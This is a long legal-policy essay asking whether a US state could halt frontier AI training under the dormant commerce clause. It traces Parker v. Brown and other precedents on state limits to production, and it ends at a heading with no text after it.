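# Can One State Halt Frontier AI Training? The Dormant Commerce Clause and State Limits on Interstate Industry

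## What is the dormant commerce clause, and what would a state halt on AI training look like?

The dormant commerce clause is a limit on state laws in the United States. The Constitution does not state it explicitly, but courts infer it from the commerce clause in Article I, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts apply the limit even where Congress has passed no law on the subject. Businesses often invoke it against state rules they dislike when they cannot persuade Congress to override them. Judges have used it against milk-price laws and a rule on truck mudflaps, but they have also rejected some challenges. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court let California hold back raisins that growers would otherwise have sold to other states.

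Any state that tried to halt frontier training, the very large computing runs that produce the most capable AI models, would face this limit. California is the obvious candidate because several leading developers are headquartered there. Whether it could impose a halt depends heavily on how it wrote the law and on how much remains of the doctrine, which the Supreme Court narrowed in 2023.

### From a power of Congress to a limit on states

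The Commerce Clause gives Congress power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations, and among the several States". As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), the clause grants this power to Congress but does not explicitly limit the states.

Before the Constitution, Rhode Island put special taxes on imported New England rum, Connecticut levied duties on goods from other states, and Virginia taxed vessels arriving from them. The framers gave Congress power over interstate trade with such measures in recent memory. Courts infer from this history that a state that revives them intrudes on a national market that the Constitution put under Congress's authority, and that a judge may refuse to enforce the state's law even if Congress has not legislated on the matter.

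The Supreme Court developed the dormant commerce clause over decades, as Justice Neil Gorsuch recounted in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the opinion on California's pork standards, which FindLaw reproduces. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that states may pass inspection, quarantine and health laws that influence commerce elsewhere, but he saw "great force" in the argument that the Commerce Clause might, by itself, bar some kinds of state regulation. The Court suggested this again in *Cooley v. Board of Wardens* (1852) while leaving the states wide room to regulate. By *Guy v. Baltimore* (1880), it had adopted the rule that a state may not build up its own commerce by burdening the industry of other states. The Court in *Guy* also preserved a large power that matters for AI. As the Court recalled in *Ross*, a state that does not purposefully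 discriminate may forbid the sale of articles that it fairly judges harmful to its citizens.

Some justices have rejected the inference entirely. Clarence Thomas (2008), in *Department of Revenue of Ky. v. Davis*, argued that Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce already includes a power to stop states from regulating it. In his view, the text therefore makes Congress responsible for curbing the states, and judges have no authority to step in where Congress has done nothing. The case concerned a Kentucky tax that treated income from other states' bonds differently from income from Kentucky's own. Most states had similar taxes, some of them for nearly a century, and Thomas thought the Court should leave Kentucky's tax in place because Congress had not acted against them.

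Justice Antonin Scalia was blunter, calling the doctrine a "judicial fraud" in his 2015 dissent in *Comptroller v. Wynne*, a case about Maryland's income tax (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2015). He objected that the Constitution contains a commerce clause but no negative one. Under settled law, Congress may permit states to do what the dormant commerce clause would otherwise forbid, provided it does so clearly. Scalia thought this congressional authorisation was illogical, because if the Constitution itself prohibits a state law, a vote in Congress should not be able to make it valid.

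The consent puzzle is easier to resolve if the limit is treated as a default that protects Congress's own power, since the holder of a power can usually waive its protection. *Congressional Power to Authorize Dormant Commerce Clause Violations* (2015) responds to the charge of fraud by arguing that Scalia and Thomas were inconsistent. Both inferred rules from the Constitution's structure in other fields, such as the rule that Congress may not commandeer state governments, so they could hardly call structural inference illegitimate here.

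Verdict's *Is the Dormant Commerce Clause a "Judicial Fraud"?* (2015) records that the two critics also differed in practice, with Scalia still willing to apply a very narrow set of the precedents and Thomas none. Their objections have never won a majority. Gorsuch observed in 2023 that the critics do not necessarily object to the ban on discrimination against other states, and that some would base it on a different clause, perhaps the one that forbids states to tax imports or exports without Congress's permission. That ban is the core of the doctrine, so the core looks fairly safe. A halt on AI training would mostly test the doctrine's other rules, which are more vulnerable.

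### The grounds of challenge

A challenger can attack a state law on three grounds, and the court's attitude differs sharply between them.

*Discrimination* means favouring in-state economic interests over out-of-state competitors, through a law's text, purpose or effect. A statute that taxed only AI models trained outside California would clearly discriminate. Once a court finds discrimination, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable non-discriminatory alternative exists. Few laws survive this test, so legislatures seldom write openly protectionist statutes. In *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memorandum for an industry group, the law firm Arnold & Porter therefore expected challengers of state AI laws to rely more on the other two grounds.

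*Pike balancing* applies to a state law that regulates even-handedly, serves a legitimate local public interest and affects interstate commerce only incidentally. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970), a dispute over where a grower could pack Arizona cantaloupes. Under this test, a court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". How much burden a court will tolerate depends on the nature of the local interest and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on interstate activity.

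The word "clearly" helps the state. So does the requirement that the challenger first show a substantial burden on interstate commerce, before the court weighs anything. Higher costs for some firms may not be enough. Arnold & Porter noted that courts rarely accepted *Pike* claims even before 2023. The test survived the pork ruling, but challengers now have a harder time winning under it.

*Extraterritoriality* is the question of when a state law unlawfully governs conduct in other states. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), the Court refused to let New York extend its milk-price rules into a neighbouring state. Later opinions stated the principle more broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court at times held that a state could not apply its statute to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce affected the state, partly to spare businesses from inconsistent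 state commands. For years lawyers treated this as a near-automatic bar. In 2023 the justices unanimously declined to strike down a law merely because it had large effects in other states, and how far the remaining doctrine reaches is still disputed.

### Preemption is a separate claim

People often confuse these grounds with preemption, in which a valid federal law displaces state law. Preemption rests on Article VI, which makes federal law supreme, and a court deciding a preemption claim looks at what Congress has enacted. In a dormant commerce clause case, the court asks what the state may do when Congress has enacted nothing relevant.

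Rubenstein stressed in *Federalism & Algorithms*, a law review article on state and federal power over AI, that only valid federal law can preempt state law. Non-binding agency guidance cannot, and an executive order generally cannot. The absence of federal rules doesn't preempt state law either, even if an industry wants a single national standard. A state that defeats a commerce clause challenge may still lose its law if Congress later passes a conflicting one. If the state loses the challenge, it may ask Congress to authorize the law.

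### Who sues, and who must prove what

The challenger is usually a company that the law restrains. In *Pike*, the melon grower sued the Arizona official in charge of enforcement. States are immune from most private suits in federal court, so challengers normally sue the responsible official and ask for an order against enforcement. Trade associations may sue for their members, as two farm groups did over California's pork law. The majority in *Wynne* said that residents of the regulating state can sue too, rejecting the idea that they should rely on voting instead.

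The US Department of Justice is another likely plaintiff against state AI laws. On 9 January 2026, it set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws it considers unlawful, including any that "unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

The challenger starts with the burden of proof on every ground. In a discrimination case, that burden shifts to the state once the challenger shows that the law discriminates. In a *Pike* case, the challenger keeps the burden of proof and must show both that the law's burden on commerce is substantial and that it clearly outweighs the local benefits. Some cases end before anyone offers proof. The trial court dismissed the pork producers' suit on the complaint alone because the facts they alleged, even if true, did not amount to a violation.

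Because lawsuits are slow, a challenger will usually start by asking for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops officials from enforcing a law while the case proceeds. The challenger must show that it will probably win and will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The court also considers the hardship to each side and the public interest. The melon grower obtained early relief because it would otherwise have lost a crop worth about $700,000, and the court issued a permanent injunction after the two sides agreed on the facts.

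For frontier training, this early ruling could matter more than the final one. The Supreme Court ruled on California's pork law in May 2023, four and a half years after voters adopted it in November 2018, which is long enough for several generations of AI models. A halt that stayed in force that long could ruin a developer that eventually won its case, while an injunction against it for the same period would allow the training runs the state wanted to prevent.

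### Where frontier training happens

Frontier training has no single location. Researchers choose the data and write the code in one place, then send the job to a computing cluster, one or more buildings full of specialised chips, which may be in another state. The cluster repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters and produces a set of files that the company can copy to servers anywhere and open to customers everywhere. The R Street Institute, in *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States*, pointed out that training relies on data centres around the US and beyond, and that the finished files have no fixed geographic home. The institute opposes state-by-state AI rules, but its description of the technology is fair. The scale of training is also unusual. Another critic of state regulation, in an essay for the Yale Journal on Regulation, wrote that a single run can take up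 to several months and called training two frontier models, one for California and one for everyone else, a billion-dollar undertaking.

Suppose a company has its head office and researchers in San Francisco, its computing clusters in Texas, and customers in all fifty states. California's legislature fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or build more capable successors with little or no human input, so it decides to stop the company's training runs above 10^26 operations.

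A California frontier model bill of February 2024 used that figure, together with a cost above $100 million. asherbenter wrote in *State-Level AI Governance* at the time that no such models yet existed, but developers have since passed that threshold. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to reach the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 such chips running at 40 per cent of that speed would take about a month, which is far more computing than ordinary business use requires.

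### Three ways to write the halt

Arnold & Porter argued that how vulnerable a state AI law is to an extraterritoriality claim depends on its in-state "hook", the local fact on which the state bases its authority to regulate. California could choose among three hooks, and each would produce a different law.

A **location ban** would forbid frontier training carried out inside the state. Its drafters would have to decide what "carried out" means. If only the location of the chips counts, the San Francisco company could carry on as before, because its chips are in Texas. A wider ban might also cover designing, launching or supervising a training run from California. That would apply to the company's researchers, though the company could try to move their jobs elsewhere.

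A **sales ban** would forbid anyone from selling or offering in California a model trained in a prohibited way, wherever the training took place. California's pork law similarly forbids the sale of meat from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The company could finish its training run in Texas and offer the model in the other forty-nine states, but to keep its Californian customers it would have to supply them with a model trained below the threshold. Because the ban would regulate sales to Californian customers, it would also apply to developers with no office or employees in the state.

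A **company-wide order** would require the company to stop frontier training everywhere, including in Texas, on the basis of its presence in California. The order would apply even if all the company's chips were in other states and it never offered the resulting model to Californians. California could issue the order to one named developer or write it as a general statute, in which case the legislature would have to define how much presence is enough. If the test were a head office in the state, a competitor run from Austin could keep training, even in the building next to the company's idle cluster.

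## Why did the Supreme Court let California hold back raisins bound for other states?

In 1940 California took control of most of its raisin crop and kept much of it off the market to support the price. Almost all the raisins consumed in the United States grew in eight counties of the state, and about 95 per cent of the crop left California. A grower and packer named Brown, who had already contracted to sell raisins from that year's crop, sued to stop the program. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). Chief Justice Harlan Fiske Stone gave two reasons why the commerce clause did not bar the program. One depended on how early the state intervened in the raisins' path to market, and the other on a weighing of state and national interests, in which federal support for the program counted heavily.

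California's prorate program limited how much of a crop growers could sell freely. It required each grower to deliver over two-thirds of the crop to a committee with legal power over its sale. Half of the crop went into a pool that the committee sold gradually on the ordinary market, and at least another fifth went into a surplus pool, mostly for by-products. Growers could sell the remaining 30 per cent themselves after paying a fee of $2.50 a ton. Buyers were offering growers $45 a ton before the program took effect, and the price rose to $55 or more immediately afterwards.

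Stone accepted that the program raised the interstate price of raisins and reduced interstate shipments "to some undetermined extent". As Meese (2023) noted in the Iowa Law Review, a private cartel with the same result would have violated the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. But the Court held that the Act did not displace the state's program.

### The grain cases on Brown's side

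Brown had two strong precedents, both from North Dakota. Farmers there sold their wheat at country elevators, whose owners graded it and shipped it by rail to markets such as Minneapolis. The state legislature concluded that buyers were cheating farmers on weight and grade. In 1919 it required buyers to hold a state licence and follow a state grading system, and let a state inspector set their profit margin.

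A cooperative elevator in the village of Embden challenged North Dakota's law in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lemke v. Farmers Grain Co.* (1922). The elevator received Minneapolis prices four times a day and deducted freight and a margin to set the price it paid farmers. There was practically no market for its grain inside North Dakota. The majority held that buying wheat in this way was interstate commerce, so the state could not control who bought it or what the buyers earned. North Dakota argued that its law applied before any interstate transaction began, but the majority answered that the law applied to the grain at the very beginning of interstate commerce.

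Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, joined by Justices Holmes and Clarke. He argued that a state could apply an inspection law to the purchases whether or not they were interstate commerce, unless Congress had occupied the field or the law directly burdened interstate commerce. He found that neither was the case. He also thought that striking down the law would leave farmers defenceless against fraud.

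North Dakota's voters adopted a revised law in November 1922, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck that down too, in *Shafer v. Farmers Grain Co* (1925). Justice Willis Van Devanter noted that buyers shipped about 90 per cent of the state's wheat to other states that consumed far more than they grew, so control over the buying also concerned the people of those states. If North Dakota's farmers were suffering, he wrote, the remedy lay with Congress, which could consider everyone affected. That reasoning was a problem for California, because the rest of the country had almost nowhere else to get raisins.

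### Why the trial court struck the program down

A three-judge federal district court ruled two to one for Brown. California argued that the program took effect before the raisins entered interstate commerce, because growers sold them to packers inside the state. Stephens (1941), in *Brown v. Parker*, looked instead at how the program worked in practice. He reasoned that raisins were finished products once the grapes had dried in the vineyard. Packers cleaned and stemmed them to make them more saleable, but this was not part of production, so California was controlling the sale of goods that already existed.

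This reading allowed Stephens to set aside *Champlin*, in which the Supreme Court had let Oklahoma limit oil output, because pumping oil was production. He grouped *Sligh* with laws keeping unfit fruit off the market and thought it irrelevant because California was withholding good raisins. He called California's program a "controlled embargo" on the state's raisin production, designed to steady prices. He relied on *Lemke* and on a later case in which a federal court had blocked North Dakota from halting wheat exports when prices fell too low.

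California pointed out that growers could still sell 30 per cent of the crop freely. Stephens was not persuaded, because the same officials could have chosen 15 per cent or nothing. He also worried that if California could release its fruit only when administrators thought the time was right, every state could do the same with every crop and industry. He added that federal law already offered growers a way to limit raisin sales.

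Judge Leon Yankwich warned in dissent that if a product escaped state control merely because its buyers lived elsewhere, many ordinary state laws would fall too. Limits on working hours and rules on factory safety, for example, reduce the quantity of goods available for export because they raise the cost of production. He relied on *Heisler v. Thomas Colliery Co.* (1922), in which the Supreme Court had upheld a Pennsylvania tax on anthracite coal although many other states depended on the coal for fuel. He also noted that people could not eat the raisins until the packers had processed them, so in his view the program dealt with the crop before it entered interstate commerce.

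Both warnings were reasonable. Under Stephens's view, once goods existed, a state could do little about an industry that sold them mainly to outsiders. Yankwich's view would let a state withhold most of the nation's supply of a product if it acted early enough.

### The mechanical test

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the district court in January 1943. Congress had passed no law prohibiting or regulating the sales. Stone began with the narrow question of whether, without such a law, a state could restrict a sale within its borders when the buyer would process the goods before shipping them out of state.

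He started from the view that the commerce clause left the states some power over local matters that affect interstate trade. A state could regulate or tax many local transactions, even when doing so materially affected that trade, as long as the measure served local ends and did not discriminate.

Stone then applied what he called a "mechanical test", which asked when interstate commerce in the raisins began. The Court had often held that manufacture was not interstate commerce, even when the processing was slight. It had upheld limits on manufacture that prevented any trade in the product, as in *Kidd v. Pearson*. It had also let states license and tax local buying by merchants who expected to resell elsewhere. No decision had stopped a state from regulating a local sale merely because the buyer would later process the goods and ship them. Stone concluded from these cases that a state may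 regulate "before any operation of interstate commerce occurs", however drastic the effect on that commerce.

The raisin trade fitted the rule because California controlled the raisins before packers processed them for shipment. Growers delivered their crop to packing plants, all inside the production zone. The packers stored the raisins for between a few days and two years, and usually stemmed, cleaned, fumigated and sorted them before shipping. The wheat buyers in *Lemke* and *Shafer*, by contrast, bought grain for immediate shipment, without reselling or processing it, so their purchases were already part of interstate commerce.

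The difference between the two cases was real, but it had little to do with the effect on other states. California deliberately kept raisins from the market, yet it won where North Dakota, which mainly policed how buyers graded and paid for wheat, had lost. The results differed because packers did some work on the raisins before shipping them. Judges could at least apply this test without estimating prices or lost shipments. A state could also meet the test without federal approval.

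### Weighing state and national interests

Stone said the mechanical test was good enough to decide this case, but added that courts were "not confined" to it.

*Formalism and Realism in Commerce Clause Jurisprudence* (Cushman, 2000) explains why the Court needed a different approach. For decades, judges had used the same categories to decide what Congress could regulate and what states could not. They treated production as a local activity with only an "indirect" effect on interstate commerce, so states could regulate it and Congress could not. *Wickard v. Filburn* ended that arrangement in the autumn of 1942. The justices let Congress penalise a farmer for growing extra wheat to use on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same could affect the national price.

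The old categories implied that if growing wheat at home affected interstate commerce enough for Congress to control it, states could no longer regulate it. Cushman argues that the Court had to separate the question of whether Congress could regulate an activity from the question of whether states could, and let both governments regulate the same activity. It did so in *Parker*, later in the same term.

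Under Stone's new approach, it no longer mattered whether a state law affected commerce "directly" or "indirectly". Where Congress had not acted and a local rule also regulated interstate commerce, judges had to reconcile the competing state and national interests. They did this by looking at all the relevant facts and asking whether the matter was suitable for local regulation in the interest of a community's safety, health and well-being. The state had a stronger case if the problem was so local that Congress might never deal with it adequately, and if local rules would leave trade between the states largely unobstructed. Its case was also stronger if the effect on national commerce matched a policy Congress had already adopted.

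On California's side, Stone described an industry in trouble for two decades. Raisins had peaked at $235 a ton in 1921. Growers planted more vines, and in most years since 1922 the price had been between $40 and $60. One University of California study estimated that a common variety cost about $50 a ton to grow on good land and $72 on land with a more usual yield. Each year the industry carried 30 to 50 per cent of its crop over to the next year unsold. Stone concluded that the problem was local and urgently needed state action. He considered the economic protection of an important industry reason enough, even without a threat to health or safety.

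He discussed the national interest in much less detail. He found that the program neither targeted nor discriminated against interstate commerce, and that its effect on that commerce was no greater than the Court had allowed before. He did not estimate how many raisins failed to reach other states or how much more their residents paid.

This is a little surprising, because Stone had given the classic reason for worrying about people outside the state in *South Carolina Highway Department v. Barnwell Brothers* (1938), which Cushman quotes: the usual political restraints on a legislature may fail when a law burdens mainly outsiders. Nearly all the customers for California's raisins lived in other states, yet Stone did not return to that concern in *Parker*. Federal support for the program may have answered it, since those customers had representatives in the Congress that made national farm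 policy.

According to Cushman, this kind of weighing became the standard way to judge non-discriminatory state laws for the rest of the century. He cites *Pike*, the cantaloupe case, as an example, though *Pike* required the burden on commerce to be "clearly" excessive and Stone's version did not. A state relying on *Parker* today would therefore probably argue in *Pike*'s terms.

### How much rested on federal approval

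The federal government had been helping raisin growers restrict supply since 1929. The Federal Farm Board lent about $11 million to growers' schemes over two years. In 1934 the Secretary of Agriculture put into effect a marketing agreement that had a control board take 15 per cent of the crop and fix minimum prices. In 1938 a federal lender, the Commodity Credit Corporation, made a loan conditional on a state program that held back a fifth of the crop.

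US Department of Agriculture officials also helped to draft the 1940 program, and the Commodity Credit Corporation lent $5,146,000 against 109,000 tons of pooled raisins on condition that California adopt it. The loan agreement gave a committee appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture control over prices and sales policy for the pledged raisins. A federal agency eventually bought 33,000 tons of them for poor relief and for export to wartime allies.

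The federal government ran similar schemes. Under the Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937, the Secretary of Agriculture could limit how much of a crop reached the market and set up reserve pools much like California's. In the year to June 1941, 28 federal programs covered milk and 19 covered other farm products. Seven affected Californian crops. Most, if not all, restricted shipments and raised or maintained prices, as the raisin program did. The Secretary could have ordered a federal program for raisins but chose to support the state's.

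The national interest that the U.S. Supreme Court weighs in a commerce clause case is usually open trade between the states. In 1940, however, Congress wanted less farm produce on the market and higher prices for it. Stone could therefore describe the program's effect as one that "it has been the policy of Congress to aid and encourage", and he saw little national interest weighing against California.

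Federal agriculture officials had helped to write the program, but the government's lawyers opposed it. At the Court's request, the Solicitor General's office filed a brief for the United States as amicus curiae, an outside party that advises a court. The office accepted that the program was consistent with federal farm law but argued that it violated both the Sherman Act and the commerce clause. Stone took facts about the loan and the drafting of the program from the brief but ruled against the lawyers' position. He treated federal policy as what Congress had enacted and what the Department of Agriculture had done under those laws.

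### The question the Court reserved

Before reaching the commerce clause, Stone rejected Brown's preemption claim that the 1937 Act displaced California's program. The Act imposed no limits on a crop until the Secretary issued an order for it, and he had issued none for raisins. The Act also anticipated cooperation with state programs. The only conflict anyone suggested was that California might push prices above "parity", the federal target meant to restore farmers' earlier purchasing power, but growers received $57.60 a ton for the 1940 crop, while parity was $80.41.

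Stone treated the loan conditions and the help with drafting as evidence that the Department of Agriculture saw no conflict either. He then wrote that the Court had "no occasion to decide" whether "the same conclusion" would follow without that collaboration and the federal loans.

This sentence comes at the end of the discussion of the 1937 Act, so "the same conclusion" means that the state program did not conflict with that Act. Stone was not reserving the question of whether a state acting without federal backing would violate the commerce clause. The way he later weighed the interests does raise a similar doubt about that question.

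### What the holding settles, and what depended on the circumstances

Stone held that the program was valid under either approach, and the mechanical test did not depend on federal support. *Parker* therefore establishes that a state does not violate the commerce clause merely by restricting local dealings in a product that will mostly leave the state, even if people elsewhere pay more and receive less. The restriction applied before processing and shipment, and it did not favour Californian buyers. Congress had not forbidden it, though Stone assumed, without deciding, that it could have.

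The weighing of interests is harder to apply to another industry. Stone tied his conclusion to the 1940 raisin crop and to "all the circumstances of this case", which included years of low prices, a national policy of limiting farm supplies, and direct federal help with the program. Without such a policy, the national interest in open trade would have counted against California, and Stone did not say how serious a local problem would then have had to be to justify the program. The justices also did not have to consider a complete halt, because growers could still produce as many raisins as they liked and the committee was supposed to sell most of what it held.

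## When may a state limit production that other states depend on?

A state may usually limit how much its industries produce, even if most of the product would have gone to other states, if the limit treats goods for export and goods for local buyers alike. It may not allow production but keep the output, or the profit from it, for its own people. The Supreme Court developed this distinction over about a century, in disputes over liquor, oranges, oil, gas, milk, minnows, electricity and water. *Parker* is one of the cases on limits, although California never tried to stop growers from producing raisins, whereas Iowa had prohibited liquor production half a century earlier.

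### Limits that applied to everyone

In the 1880s Iowa banned the manufacture of intoxicating liquor except for mechanical, medicinal, culinary or sacramental purposes. J. S. Kidd ran a distillery in Polk County under a county permit, and his sworn monthly reports showed that he sold all his liquor outside Iowa. The state courts ordered him to stop distilling altogether, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *Kidd v. Pearson* (1888).

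Kidd's lawyers argued that alcohol was a useful commodity, that Iowa itself recognised it as lawful for some purposes, and that no state could block its export. Justice Lucius Lamar, whose opinion FindLaw reproduces, was willing to concede that a state could not impede the export of lawfully made goods, but Iowa had prevented these goods from being lawfully made. He wrote that manufacture turns raw materials into something useful, whereas commerce consists of buying, selling and transporting. If commerce included making anything its maker hoped to sell in another state, Congress alone would control farming, fishing, mining and every other branch of industry. Whether Congress or the state governed a factory would then depend on where its owner privately intended to sell.

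*Kidd* is an imperfect precedent for even-handed limits. Iowa's highest court read the four exceptions as covering only sales inside the state, so a distiller could make medicinal alcohol for Iowans but not for anyone in Illinois. Lamar agreed with that reading and saw no constitutional problem, because he considered only the stage at which the state had intervened. A modern court would probably accept a ban on distilling for all buyers, but it would ask why only Iowans could have the permitted alcohol.

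Florida's 1911 citrus law applied to goods that already existed. It banned the sale or shipment of citrus fruit that was immature or otherwise unfit for consumption, and the state prosecuted S. J. Sligh for delivering a carload of such oranges to a railway for shipment to Alabama. Sligh argued that Florida had no authority to protect the health of people in other states. In *Sligh v. Kirkwood* (1915), Justice William Day wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that citrus was one of Florida's great industries and that the legislature could protect its reputation in the states where most of the fruit was sold. Congress had not regulated unripe fruit, and Florida's ban covered local sales as well as exports.

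States had a different reason to limit oil production. Wells in a shared pool draw oil from under one another's land and depend on natural gas pressure to lift it. If one owner produces at full speed, the neighbours must do the same or lose their share, and together they waste the pressure. An Oklahoma statute of 1915 prohibited waste, which it defined to include production beyond market demand, and a state commission rationed output from the fields. The Champlin Refining Company had its own pipelines, refinery and 263 retail petrol stations, and could have used every barrel it produced. The commission still limited its Oklahoma City wells to about 6 per cent of what they could yield. In *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the orders because they applied only to production. Justice Pierce Butler reasoned that production was mining, not interstate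 commerce, even if the oil left the state immediately.

Buyers in other states did not go short despite the cut to 6 per cent. The commission had always allowed each pool to produce enough to meet market demand. It estimated that American wells and imports could supply more than 5 million barrels a day, against demand of 2.8 million. The price fell from over two dollars a barrel to 35 cents while the orders were in force. *Champlin* therefore shows how severely a state may restrict one producer, but it gives weaker support to a limit that would leave outside buyers without supplies.

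### Kansas and the unused gas quotas

The Hugoton gas field in Kansas also had wells that drained one another. The state gave each well a production quota meant to let its owner eventually recover roughly the amount of gas under the land. An owner who produced less than the quota built up a credit to use later.

Five interstate pipelines had long-term contracts for much of the field's gas. Most were old and did not require the pipelines to pay for gas they left in the ground. When demand fell in the early 1980s, the pipelines took gas first from suppliers they would have had to pay anyway, and in effect used the Kansas field for storage. Other wells, including some that supplied buyers inside Kansas, kept producing. By September 1982 the slower wells had built up 518 billion cubic feet of unused quota, including lapsed credits that owners could easily revive.

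In 1983 the Kansas commission decided that owners who left their credits unused for too long would lose them permanently. It hoped this threat would make the pipelines buy more Kansas gas. Northwest Central, one of the pipelines, argued that Kansas would benefit at other states' expense either way. If the pipelines bought more Kansas gas, producers elsewhere would sell less. If they did not, gas meant for interstate buyers would drain towards wells that supplied Kansas.

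Justice William Brennan, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, rejected both complaints in *Northwest Central Pipeline Corp. v. State Corporation Commission of Kansas* (1989). He found that the rule did not discriminate, because it cancelled credits wherever the gas was going, and any drift of gas towards Kansas buyers was speculative and contrary to what the commission wanted. Applying *Pike* balancing, he found that Kansas had a substantial interest in preventing waste and protecting each owner's share, and that the extra production it hoped for was not a "clearly excessive" burden on trade, even if producers in other states lost sales.

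Federal law helped Kansas considerably. The Natural Gas Act expressly left "production or gathering" to state regulation, and Brennan reasoned that Congress must have expected this to have some effect on interstate trade. Federal policy at the time also encouraged the production of cheap gas, and the Kansas field had plenty of it. Brennan could therefore rely on *Parker*, where California's program had also suited federal policy. If Congress had not divided authority over an industry in this way, a state regulating it would have to rely on the neutrality of its rule and on *Pike* balancing alone. Kansas was also trying to get more gas out of the ground, so the justices did not have to weigh a deliberate reduction in supply.

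### Keeping the output at home

Oklahoma's limits on oil survived in *Champlin*, but the state had earlier lost a case about natural gas. A 1907 act reserved the gas pipeline business for Oklahoma corporations that carried gas only within the state. A company that connected its line to one leading out of the state would forfeit its charter and its property. Oklahoma defended the act as a conservation measure.

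In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma v. Kansas Nat. Gas Co* (1911), usually cited as *West v. Kansas Natural Gas*, Justice Joseph McKenna wrote that the act did nothing about waste and was directed at any use of the gas outside Oklahoma. He contrasted it with an Indiana law that stopped well owners from letting gas escape into the air, which the Court had upheld because it protected everyone with a right to draw on the pool. He reasoned that if Oklahoma could keep its gas, Pennsylvania could keep its coal and the northwestern states their timber, and "embargo may be retaliated by embargo". According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Haskell v. Kansas Natural Gas Co* (1912), a second case on the same act, a state may regulate how people remove gas from the earth but may not forbid them to send it to other states afterwards.

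West Virginia tried a milder restriction, letting pipeline companies export gas only after they had met demand inside the state. Pennsylvania and Ohio, which relied on that gas, sued and won in *Pennsylvania v. West Virginia* (1923). The majority held that a state could not give its own consumers first claim on a product of interstate trade, and noted that West Virginia had encouraged the export business for years and profited from it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He thought a state could regulate its products until they began moving to another state, and could favor its own residents in doing so.

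### Boston's milk

*H. P. Hood & Sons v. Du Mond* (1949) is the hardest of these cases to classify because New York's milk law, unlike those gas laws, did not openly favour local buyers.

Boston got about 90 per cent of its fluid milk from outside Massachusetts, including roughly 8 per cent from New York. Hood, a Boston dealer, collected milk from farmers at three depots in New York and shipped it out the same day. It asked New York for a licence to open a fourth depot at Greenwich, ten miles from one of its existing depots and twelve from another. Hood met all the requirements on character, finance and equipment, but state law also required the agriculture commissioner to refuse a new plant that would cause "destructive competition in a market already adequately served". The commissioner refused the licence, finding that the depot would attract twenty to thirty new farmers, that rival plants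 would lose milk and face higher costs, and that the New York city of Troy might run short in the lean season.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Hood by five votes to four. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that a state may burden interstate trade to protect health and safety or to prevent fraud, but held that it may not reduce that trade for its own economic advantage. He asked whether Michigan could hold back cars until its own dealers had enough, and whether Ohio could then retaliate by holding back tyres. He wrote that under the commerce clause a producer could be certain that "no home embargoes will withhold his exports".

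Read literally, Jackson's principle would have made the raisin program unconstitutional too, since California had cut shipments to raise its growers' incomes. He distinguished *Parker* because Hood's milk, unlike the raisins, left the state unprocessed, and because no federal body had backed New York's refusal. He added that he knew of no reason Congress could not authorise states to hold back goods for local needs.

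Justice Hugo Black thought the majority had ended *Parker*'s use as a precedent by confining it to its precise facts. He pointed out that nobody had shown any wish to keep milk from Boston, and that the same law would have protected Hood's existing depots if a dealer supplying New Yorkers had asked to open a new one. Justice Felix Frankfurter also thought the commissioner would have refused any newcomer, wherever the milk was going. He wanted to send the case back for evidence on how much the extra competition would harm the industry and how much the refusal would harm interstate trade.

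The dissenters had a reasonable point about the record. The refusal looked like hoarding largely because the commissioner had cited Troy's needs and the interests of local plants. A rule that treats all buyers alike can therefore still fail if officials use it to keep supplies or business for residents.

### Minnows, electricity and water

The later cases are easier to classify. Oklahoma barred people from shipping minnows out of state for sale if the minnows came from its natural waters, and it prosecuted a Texas dealer who had bought a load from a licensed Oklahoma seller. In *Hughes v. Oklahoma* (1979), the Court struck down the law because Oklahoma had chosen the most discriminatory way to conserve minnows, placing no limit on how many minnows licensed dealers could catch or sell within the state. The Court also overruled *Geer v. Connecticut* (1896), which had let a state keep wild game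 within its borders on the theory that its people owned the game in common. Day had cited *Geer* in *Sligh*, but his conclusion about unripe oranges does not depend on it.

New Hampshire's regulators withdrew a utility's long-standing permission to export cheap hydroelectric power from the Connecticut River, so that the savings would go to customers inside the state. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the state, because a state may not reserve for its residents either a privately produced commodity or the savings it brings. New Hampshire relied on a clause in the Federal Power Act about state control of hydroelectric exports. The Court held that the clause preserved only whatever lawful authority a state already had, and so did not provide the clear congressional authorisation a state needs to discriminate.

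*Sporhase v. Nebraska* (1982) concerned a farm that straddled the border with Colorado. The owners pumped groundwater on the Nebraska side and used it on both sides without the permit that Nebraska required for exports. The Court accepted in principle the permit conditions tied to conservation and public welfare, since Nebraska also restricted its own residents' use of water. But Nebraska also required the receiving state to allow exports of its own water to Nebraska, which Colorado did not. The Court struck down that condition because it blocked exports to Colorado even when water was plentiful, and so was not closely tied to conservation.

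One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether outside buyers may compete on equal terms for whatever the state still allows people to produce. Champlin could sell its permitted oil anywhere, but the Texan could not take any Oklahoma minnows home to sell, however many the state's own anglers used. New York's milk law passes this test as written, so *Hood* adds a second question, about the reason for the restriction.

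### Why calling something "manufacture" no longer settles the case

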